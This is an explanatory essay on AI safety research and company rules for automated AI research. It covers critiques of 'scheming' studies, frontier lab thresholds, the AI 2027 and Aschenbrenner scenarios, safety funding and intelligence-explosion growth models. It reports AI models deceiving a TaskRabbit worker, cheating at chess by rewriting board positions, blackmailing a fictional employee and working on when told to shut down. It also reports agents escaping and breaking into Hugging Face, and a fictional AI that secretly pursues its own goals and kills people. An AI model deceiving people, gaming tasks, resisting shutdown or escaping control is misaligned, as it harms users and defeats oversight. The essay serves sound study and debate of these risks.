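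Isolation from other fields causes problems even when the research is good. Specialists in language processing complained to Ford that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences. A former OpenAI employee described a different problem within the company, an "enormous apparatus" of lawyers and communications staff who checked papers mostly for how they would look, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start.

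Some of the field's critics also publish with unusual forms of review. The editors of the issue that contained Ahmed's paper told Hendrix that the issue's contributors had reviewed one another's work. They said some of the papers had been hard to publish elsewhere because reviewers thought them too negative or objected to their discussion of power. That may be true, but safety researchers could make a similar complaint about the academics who dismissed them for years.

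### Scheming and the chimpanzees

These habits matter most in research on "scheming", in which an AI covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its makers. Bostrom's treacherous turn is an extreme example. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the successor to Hogarth's taskforce, compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They say they want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

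The best-known ape was Washoe, a chimpanzee who lived in a trailer, wore clothes and learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, was so hopeful that he imagined taking his own chimpanzee, Nim, to Africa as an interpreter. But his videos of Nim's exchanges with the trainers showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted. One of Nim's longest sentences had 16 signs and consisted entirely of demands for an orange. After Terrace published his results, the funding disappeared. His colleagues had collected impressive anecdotes without working out how often an ape would produce them by chance.

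Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the work on scheming. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker from the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. In one study, models gave wrong answers about dangerous subjects after researchers told them to, which may show only that models follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74 per cent of its games, which Summerfield's team accepts as cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, some of which may simply have been poor play.

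They also thought that sinister settings made ordinary behaviour look worse. If researchers tell a model to finish its task no matter what and also to shut itself down, it will sometimes keep working. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, might waver in much the same way without alarming anyone.

Summerfield and colleagues explain these weaknesses in a way that resembles the loop insiders describe. They say most of the papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a "tight-knit community" that expects general AI soon, so these authors may be too quick to see a rogue machine. None of the main studies had yet passed peer review, as far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, and their own paper was also a preprint.

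A researcher who had worked on several of the studies welcomed the criticism and agreed with much of it, but argued that the need for controls depends on an experiment's purpose. Controls are essential for estimating how often a model would misbehave in normal use, but matter less for showing that a model is capable of a complicated deception, since one clear case may be enough. If a developer claims that its model always behaves well, a single failure refutes the claim. The researcher said that an experiment in which models blackmailed a fictional employee was of this last kind, and that its authors had stated prominently that the situation was artificial.

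The two sides disagreed more sharply about words such as "pretend" and "understand". Summerfield and colleagues compared a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. The researcher replied that users deal with the character, not the actor, so the character's apparent aims matter for safety. Another participant added that nobody can define deception without mentioning what the deceiver believes. These are good reasons to keep the words, but researchers still need to test simpler explanations first, such as a factual mistake or obedience to a badly written instruction.

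The reply works well for careful researchers but less well for people who quote them. An artificial experiment can show that an AI might blackmail someone, but a campaigner or a minister usually wants to know whether it will. Better evidence on that has to come from outside such experiments. The break-in at Hugging Face is one example, since it is hard to blame on a script that invited the agents to misbehave. According to Common Dreams, researchers also gathered nearly 700 incidents of apparent scheming that users had reported on X between October 2025 and March 2026. Those users weren't following a laboratory's script either, but they chose which cases to post, and nobody counted the conversations in which nothing went wrong.

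## Planning for automated AI research, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, companies, scenario writers and funders began planning for the possibility of an intelligence explosion that moves faster than people can test each new model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind list the ability to write excellent machine-learning code in their safety rules, alongside the ability to help make biological weapons. Writing such code harms nobody directly, but the companies fear it could lead to an intelligence explosion of this kind.

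### Thresholds at three companies

In 2023 the AI evaluator METR proposed that developers decide in advance which AI abilities would call for stronger precautions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy, the first of which was Anthropic, in September 2023. METR began as a team at a research centre that Paul Christiano had founded, so the idea came from people who had been arguing about takeoff for years.

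Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set out the companies' thresholds for automated research.

| Company | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Ambitious security projects, logs of all important AI development, alignment tests, and a risk report with outside review |
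| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Security level 3, and a safety case before release or risky internal use |
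| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Security level 4, if the whole industry adopts it, and the same safety case |

The security levels come from RAND, an American research organisation. At level 3 a company should be able to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees from stealing a model, and at level 4 it should withstand most operations by the best state hackers. Google DeepMind recommends level 4 because a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to reach far greater abilities in a short time. This reasoning applies Good's 1965 argument to the theft of models.

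Anthropic's test of speed is demanding because it requires the rate of progress to double, so that two years' progress happens in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and meeting the test would take an 81-fold gain in a year. Doubling every researcher's productivity might not be enough, for instance if researchers then had to queue for computers.

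The measurable part of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is a fivefold speed-up, which would trigger a halt late. If each generation takes four weeks and the pace has to last for four months, OpenAI will have built about four new generations before it must stop. A superhuman AI research scientist could trigger the halt sooner, but OpenAI has not defined what would count as one. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* adds that OpenAI named no outside evaluators for self-improvement when it released GPT-5.5, although it had them for biology and hacking. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's rules, also criticises them for depending on the company's own judgement. Google DeepMind can also continue developing a model without a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, as long as nobody releases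 the model or uses it internally in risky ways.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. It now separates its own plans from a more ambitious list of measures for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone. It argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that passes the threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one like it. This promise does not apply in a close race, when the temptation to rush is greatest.

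These rules suit a gradual takeoff much better than a sudden one. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and OpenAI's measurable test takes several months to complete, so neither would help much in a takeoff that lasted days. The companies are planning for a takeoff closer to the one Christiano expected in 2018, in which automated research speeds up visibly before it becomes uncontrollable.

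### What happened when OpenAI reached a Critical threshold

OpenAI has already had to act on a Critical rating, though for hacking rather than self-improvement. On 7 August 2026 it found early evidence that its Astra model might have reached that level, and it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. By then it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, because its agents had got out and broken into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. The break-in and tests of hacking ability explain these delays without any theory of takeoff.

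The delays also show how hard it might be to halt self-improvement. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the computing power used for experiments on that class of model fell by 59 per cent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. Stopping work on one dangerous model is a reasonable response to a hacking threat, but it would be a weaker response to an intelligence explosion, because researchers could keep improving AI with the spare computers and the older models.

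OpenAI is trying to automate research as quickly as it thinks is safe. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It also said it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve AI systems.

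In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that the company focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He cited Kurzweil's predictions from the 1990s, said no laboratory could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. OpenAI distinguishes a supervised AI researcher from full self-improvement, but the supervised researcher could easily turn out to be the "superhuman research-scientist agent" whose development is supposed to make the company stop.

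### Aschenbrenner's case for a national race

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked for the FTX Future Fund and then on OpenAI's alignment team, until OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. Two months later he published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays about 165 pages long. He argued that it was strikingly plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and that the American government would have to take charge of such AI.

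Aschenbrenner reached the date by counting orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. He estimated that the computing power behind the best models grew by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that better algorithms added as much again. Together these make a tenfold gain each year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He also counted the improvement from removing obvious handicaps, such as a chatbot's inability to use a computer. Four years of such progress had taken OpenAI from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4. He expected a similar jump by the end of 2027.

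He then turned to the intelligence explosion, in a chapter that opens with Good's famous paragraph. He argued that companies could run the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers, who might fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. His estimates are fairly solid for computing power, which companies can buy, but weaker for the step from more computing power to a machine that can replace a researcher, because nothing on the chart measures that ability.

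Aschenbrenner then applied Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage to countries instead of projects. He argued that whoever had superintelligence first would have overwhelming military power, and that Chinese spies could steal it from poorly guarded American laboratories. He therefore wanted strict security at those laboratories, with their data centres and power stations built in America or closely allied countries. He expected a government project to take over by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a lead of a year or two would also help with safety, since a country two months ahead would not have time to stop and fix a dangerous model.

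That argument holds if the lead stays the same size while America races. But China can read the essay too, and a declared race gives it a reason to spend more and take greater risks. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme for general AI modelled on the Manhattan Project. By December 2026 the companies had signed a voluntary accord and were still running their own laboratories. Washington was already worried about Chinese AI before Aschenbrenner wrote the essay, and had begun restricting sales of advanced chips in October 2022. He has also started an investment fund that profits if he is right about the AI boom, which gives him a financial reason to repeat a forecast he seems to believe.

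### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. He already had an unusually good forecasting record. In 2021 he described the next five years of AI, year by year, and correctly predicted widespread chatbots and American restrictions on chips. "AI 2027", which he published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, uses the same year-by-year format.

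AI 2027 was written a few months of the story at a time, with each part based on what would follow from the one before, and earlier drafts were discarded and restarted. It also drew on about 25 exercises in which people played governments, companies and AIs, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Separate papers supported its estimates of computing power, timelines, takeoff, security and what goals the AIs would have.

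In the story, an invented American company called OpenBrain uses its AIs mainly to speed up its own research. By March 2027 they write code better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Progress in algorithms becomes only about four times faster, because computing power still limits experiments. By the autumn progress is around 50 times faster, and the newest AI is secretly working towards its own goals. In one ending, a committee decides that OpenBrain should keep racing against China, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the other, the committee chooses to slow down, and OpenBrain rebuilds the system in a form that people can understand, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

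One of the two methods behind the date extrapolates the trend in METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. In one version of the calculation, each doubling of this length takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, all the later ones together take 45 more, so AI can do tasks of any length after 50 months. A physicist who writes as titotal pointed out that this happens almost regardless of how short the tasks are at the start. Yudkowsky's 1996 argument about ever faster computers had the same mathematical form. The AI 2027 team corrected several details but defended the accelerating curve, arguing that someone who can manage a one-year project has already learned most of what a ten-year project requires. That is a plausible guess, but the measurements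 available in 2025 could not settle it.

AI 2027 took its title from the year its team considered single most likely, though Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when it was published. In December 2025, a new forecasting model put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had. When the team checked its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the story. After several strong new AI models came out, Kokotajlo brought his median for automated coding forward in spring 2026, to mid-2028. Forecasts that move this much within a few months are a poor basis for any policy that depends on a particular year.

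Other parts of AI 2027 have held up better. In January 2027 of the story, OpenBrain's safety team finds that an AI could probably break into other companies' computers and survive there. Real agents broke into Hugging Face six months before that date, although they did not copy themselves or try to escape for good. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher one year after the superhuman coder appears in the story. The most important chapters, in which a machine far more capable than people pursues its own aims, cannot yet be checked against real events.

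### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month as AI 2027. They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Factories took around 40 years to gain much from electric power, because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people to change how they work. A breakthrough can speed up invention without doing much to speed up changes in how people work, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous.

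Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to remain in control. They think a system's power depends on what it is allowed to do as well as how clever it is, and that much human work will become supervising AI. Their evidence is strongest for hospitals, law firms and government offices, and weaker for AI laboratories, where the people who build a tool can start using it the same day. Between January and August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI went from modest use of coding agents to using more than $600 worth a day. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that faster research still has to wait for experiments and new real-world data.

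OpenAI responded to the break-in much as they would recommend. It isolated its agents more strictly, watched them more closely and gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the work. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being watched. Ordinary control works while people can still tell what a system is doing, but Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI was gradually losing the ability to rely on one of its main tools, reading the reasoning that models write out before they act.

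Kokotajlo has also disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor, of Princeton, about whether anyone should write scenarios. Kokotajlo thinks a writer who has to say what happens each month will notice steps that do not fit. He has urged sceptics to write their own scenarios, and his organisation offered prizes for alternatives. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such forecasts mean much, because nobody has a record of predicting superintelligence and so there is no way to tell a good probability from a bad one. They prefer policies that would help in many different futures.

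Scenarios are useful for rehearsal but are a poor source of probabilities. A company working through one may discover that nobody has the authority to stop a training run, which is useful to know even if the scenario's dates are wrong. Kokotajlo's successful 2021 forecast only partly strengthens the case for using scenarios to estimate probabilities, because he was predicting what people would do with larger versions of systems that already existed.

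The three views conflict most sharply over secrecy. Aschenbrenner wanted laboratories to hide their discoveries from China, which would mean restricting open models. Kokotajlo wants the public to know what companies are building internally, since a secret intelligence explosion is the central danger in his story. He would also like governments to be able to slow it down, ideally by agreement with China. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into protecting hospitals and power grids against attack, helping public agencies use AI well, and keeping models open so that no company or state controls them all.

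In a joint article in *Asterisk* in November 2025, the last two camps agreed that AI able to do everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems, companies should be more transparent, and governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. A government could adopt those measures without deciding which camp is right about 2027.

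### The money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including an estimated $400 million to AI safety. Its grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The chief executive, Alexander Berger, attributed the increase to better AI models, which had made safety experiments more useful, and to researchers now lacking money and staff more than promising ideas.

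Timelines also influenced Berger, who had spent most of his career there on global health and American policy and was at first sceptical about the work on AI. He wrote that he had begun each of the past few years half expecting progress to slow, but it had not, and that people with short timelines had made much better predictions than he had. He cited METR's time horizons and AI systems that were helping to build software. The evidence that persuaded him was recent and measurable, unlike the arguments Karnofsky had to rely on in 2016. In a footnote, Berger added that this kind of extrapolation can also drive bubbles.

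In March 2026 Berger warned that spending on AI might not rise dramatically that year. By May the organisation expected to direct about $1 billion to AI from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It said shorter timelines had shifted it from waiting for applications towards creating new organisations. Staff would identify a gap, find someone to lead a project and help start it. They wanted, for example, more outside auditors and better technology for checking whether countries are keeping to an agreement on AI.

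Starting new organisations is a slightly odd response to a short timeline. It takes far more staff time per dollar than expanding existing ones, and Berger expected the benefits to come largely in 2027 and 2028. A funder who was sure that AI research would be fully automated within a year would probably give the money to groups that could spend it immediately. Coefficient Giving takes short timelines seriously, but it describes its approach as diversified and has no single theory of how to make AI go well. It also has too few people who can judge grants, which limits its spending whatever it believes.

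Money is also coming from other funders. Longview Philanthropy, which grew out of effective altruism, advises wealthy donors and runs a shared fund for work on advanced AI. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, held about a quarter of the company after its reorganisation in October 2025. The foundation promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience" (protection against AI's risks), but did not say how it would divide the money or how soon it would spend it.

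The largest sum comes from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the share price when the company went public in November 2026. The founders have not said how much will go to AI safety. Dario Amodei presented the pledge in an essay that dealt with inequality as well as the dangers of AI, and much of the money could go to health or poverty. The founders might also take decades to give it away, and its value will change with the share price. Even so, if 5 per cent went to AI safety over ten years, that would be $560 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving spent on the subject in 2025.

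Such a gift would leave much of the field dependent on the success of a company it is supposed to scrutinise. A long pause in AI development might be good for safety but would probably reduce the value of the shares. Donors can reduce this conflict of interest by selling early, or by giving the money to trustees with no stake in Anthropic.

### Story, evidence or wealth?

The thresholds for automated research show the story's influence most clearly. OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category because it feared an acceleration too fast to follow, and Google DeepMind warns of rapidly improving, possibly superhuman systems, though neither company had seen this happen. Without the idea of an intelligence explosion, a company might still have guarded its best coding model as a trade secret, but it would hardly have promised to stop building a better one.

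The story of an intelligence explosion explains much less about why companies are automating AI research. AI researchers are extremely expensive, and coding is one of the things language models do best. Even a company that had never heard of I. J. Good would want to replace costly labour with cheap computing, as it would in customer service. Belief in an intelligence explosion probably affects how much priority companies give the work. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but does not put that first, because it considers self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent.

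In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its original promise, citing competition, even though it still considered automated research dangerous and the prospect was closer than when it made the promise. In this case, competition shaped the company's commitments more than the story of an intelligence explosion did.

Advances in AI capabilities explain much of the timing of funding for AI safety, and new wealth explains most of its scale. Coefficient Giving has worked on AI since 2015, before any of today's models existed, but its technical grants more than tripled in the year when experiments became easier. The Anthropic fortune comes from customers paying for Claude and investors expecting them to pay much more. The founders' beliefs about superintelligence will matter when they decide where the money goes.

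## Does self-improvement lead to an explosion? Arguments and evidence to 2026

The companies that set thresholds for automated research fear an AI that keeps speeding up its own development. AI could help people build better AI for decades without this acceleration, because each improvement might make the next one harder to find. An intelligence explosion requires improvements to come faster and faster, and a simple equation shows under what conditions they would.

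### The growth equation

dI/dt = c·I^a

Here I is a system's intelligence on some numerical scale, and dI/dt is how quickly it rises. The constant c sets the starting speed, and the exponent a sets how much a more intelligent system speeds up its own improvement. If intelligence starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year, growth begins at 10 per cent a year whatever the exponent.

| Exponent a | Intelligence after ten years | Time to grow a thousandfold | The same, with c doubled |
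|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 612 years | 306 years |
| 1 | 2.72 | 69 years | 35 years |
| 2 | infinite | just under 10 years | just under 5 years |

Starting twice as fast halves the time each doubling of intelligence takes but doesn't change the pattern. With an exponent of 0.5, the first three doublings take about 8, 12 and 17 years. With an exponent of 2, they take 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years. Bostrom's faster example, in which AI gets easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent, has an exponent of 2. After one year, intelligence is between 1.10 and 1.11 in all three cases, so it would be hard to tell them apart from early measurements.

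No physical system can follow the last case to infinity, because it would run out of energy, materials or room for improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives a further reason. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can help. If that always takes at least a month, only a limited number of generations can appear before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth could still be extraordinarily fast. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published a calculation about ever faster computers in 1985, and Yudkowsky made much the same one in 1996. The calculation reaches infinity only because the time between generations shrinks towards zero, and no chip factory could produce new generations that quickly.

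Ord thinks a more plausible explosion would have several phases. Growth would accelerate while AI took over research from people, settle into a faster but steady exponential once AI generations could get no shorter, and finally level off. That could still be dangerous, because even if AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Thorstad's case against the explosion

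The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the story's assumptions about growth after that. Many other critics doubt that machines will ever be generally intelligent. Thorstad takes the hypothesis to be that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a fundamental break in human history. Most believers imagine a machine hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than a person. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years, so Thorstad thinks the story requires faster growth.

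He gives five reasons for doubt: the claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, good ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks slow growth, physical limits stop it, and intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

His demand for strong evidence is fair, because rapid growth often ends. In 1960, when world population growth was accelerating, a well-known model projected that the population would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion. But accelerating growth can last a long time. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that, over the past million years, human population and output grew faster as the population rose. A hyperbola, the curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, can describe much of a process well even though it is wrong about the end.

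Thorstad compares the search for ideas to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Research on computer chips became about eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, but chips kept improving because companies put far more people and money into the work. In an intelligence explosion, AI would supply the extra researchers. Thorstad's examples show that problems get harder, but not whether they would get harder faster than the research workforce grew.

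Bottlenecks are a strong argument against unlimited growth. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of a process's time become instantaneous and the rest take as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. One slow step, such as building a factory, could therefore limit the speed of the whole process. The argument is much less reassuring about safety, since a tenfold acceleration might already be too fast for governments to follow.

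Computer hardware also faces physical limits. Transistors in the best circuits are only about ten atoms across, and engineers cannot push much more power through them without causing overheating. But it is unclear how much improvement these limits still allow, and better software might achieve a great deal on existing chips.

Thorstad's last reason is that growth in computing power need not bring equal growth in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a review of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Ord points out that the result for chess depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying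 a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear gain in ratings is an exponential gain in odds. This weakens Thorstad's argument, but it doesn't help believers in an intelligence explosion much either, because nobody knows which scale best describes the ability to improve AI.

Thorstad is most persuasive against Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis mainly by arguing that a fairly small difference between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. The example also conflates intelligence with skill at design, since Turing probably had contemporaries who were more intelligent but could not have designed a computer.

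Bostrom argued in more detail that a machine might improve quickly by reading a large library or running on better hardware. Thorstad accepts this but sees no reason why it would carry the machine far beyond people. Bostrom's case for an explosion also assumed that a roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. In fact the effort had grown enormously, and capacity is not the same as intelligence. With both points corrected, the history suggests that AI gets harder to improve.

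Chalmers and Bostrom therefore did not show that the exponent would stay high enough for an explosion. Thorstad says only that those who expect an explosion have not yet met their burden of proof, without showing that the exponent would fall. Recent economic models are attempts to meet that burden by estimating the exponent from data.

### Models of growth through software

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider whether better software could cause an explosion while the stock of chips stays fixed. The group includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and prominent academics who have warned about AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They focus on software because an improved AI can start work almost at once, whereas new chip factories take years to build. They estimate that one leading company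 already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, if AI matched them at today's running costs.

Their model depends on r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, AI adds research labour faster than new ideas become harder to find, and progress accelerates. This is equivalent to an exponent above 1 in the growth equation. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9.

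Averaged across the three areas, the estimates imply an exponent of about 1.39, which means each doubling in software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total. By then progress is more than ten times faster than at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The model also implies that software quality becomes infinite before the end of the nineteenth month, so it must stop holding soon after the ninth doubling.

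This calculation starts from the point when AI can do all AI research and assumes that nothing else limits progress. The estimates are also very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the plausible range for r extends well below 1, where progress would slow down. Researchers measured labour by counting people who had published papers, which is a crude measure of the work done inside companies. Computing power was growing rapidly during the same years, so they may have credited software with gains that came from chips. But the data mostly leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which could make the estimates of r too low. The averages also imply that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress, while economists usually assume they make less than twice as much because researchers duplicate one another's work.

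*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. It called the evidence inconclusive but said that accelerating growth driven by software was plausible enough to prepare for.

Limited computing power may be the most serious obstacle to an explosion. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily staff and computing power could replace each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, when wages rose by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, companies used about 2.6 per cent more computing per employee. A figure above 1 means that extra researchers can make up for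 a shortage of chips fairly well, which leaves an explosion possible.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power, assuming that researchers must test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. The figure fell to about zero. In that case, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, and software alone could cause an explosion only if ideas became easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu think unlikely.

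The two models lead to different interpretations of the same history. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages and companies bought more of it, as they would if it could replace staff. But the largest AI models grew so quickly that an experiment on nearly the same scale became more expensive relative to wages, and companies still paid for these experiments, as they would if they could not do without them. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Their study is most useful for showing what companies would have to disclose before anyone could settle the question.

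Chan and colleagues consider ways around the shortage. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small experiments, and AI might learn to do this better. But training a leading model can take three months or more, and there is little evidence about how much anyone could shorten that. Some research tasks may also stay hard to automate. They concluded in September 2026 that the productivity gains from automated research were not yet large enough to start an explosion, but were probably getting close.

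### AI's share of the work at Anthropic

The best current evidence comes from the companies that would notice an explosion first. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work at a high level, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

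The rise is remarkable, but the share does not measure speed. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, they would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, if people spend a lot of time checking Claude's work.

The figures for code are even more striking, and harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) described a securities filing in which Anthropic said that Claude had written over 90 per cent of its code contributions in September, and that the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. According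 to The Decoder, Anthropic accepted that the eightfold figure overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that eight times as much code of the same quality would mean that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

Making staff more productive also does not speed up AI progress by the same factor. In the spring, Anthropic estimated that productivity would have to rise roughly 40-fold, ten times the fourfold gain it had reported, to double overall progress. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that making staff about five times faster would be enough. The gap between the two estimates shows how uncertain the effect of staff productivity on overall progress was.

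METR then measured the pace more directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

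The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they would in an ordinary scientific study.

A doubling matters because Anthropic made it one of its thresholds. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but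 thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Faster research and sustained acceleration

METR's assessment is good evidence that AI already speeds up AI research, but much weaker evidence about the exponent, because a single jump in pace is like doubling c in the growth equation. Progress has jumped before without AI doing much of the work. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024. Companies were then turning to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People had found these better methods, and growth settled at a higher rate.

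Better evidence of an explosion would be several increases in pace, each caused by better AI and arriving sooner than the last, while computing power and staff stayed about the same. Ord argues that even then, measurements over a limited period could not prove that the acceleration would last. He suggests that companies report how long each generation of AI takes to build. If that time stopped falling, growth might remain very fast but would be less likely to keep accelerating.

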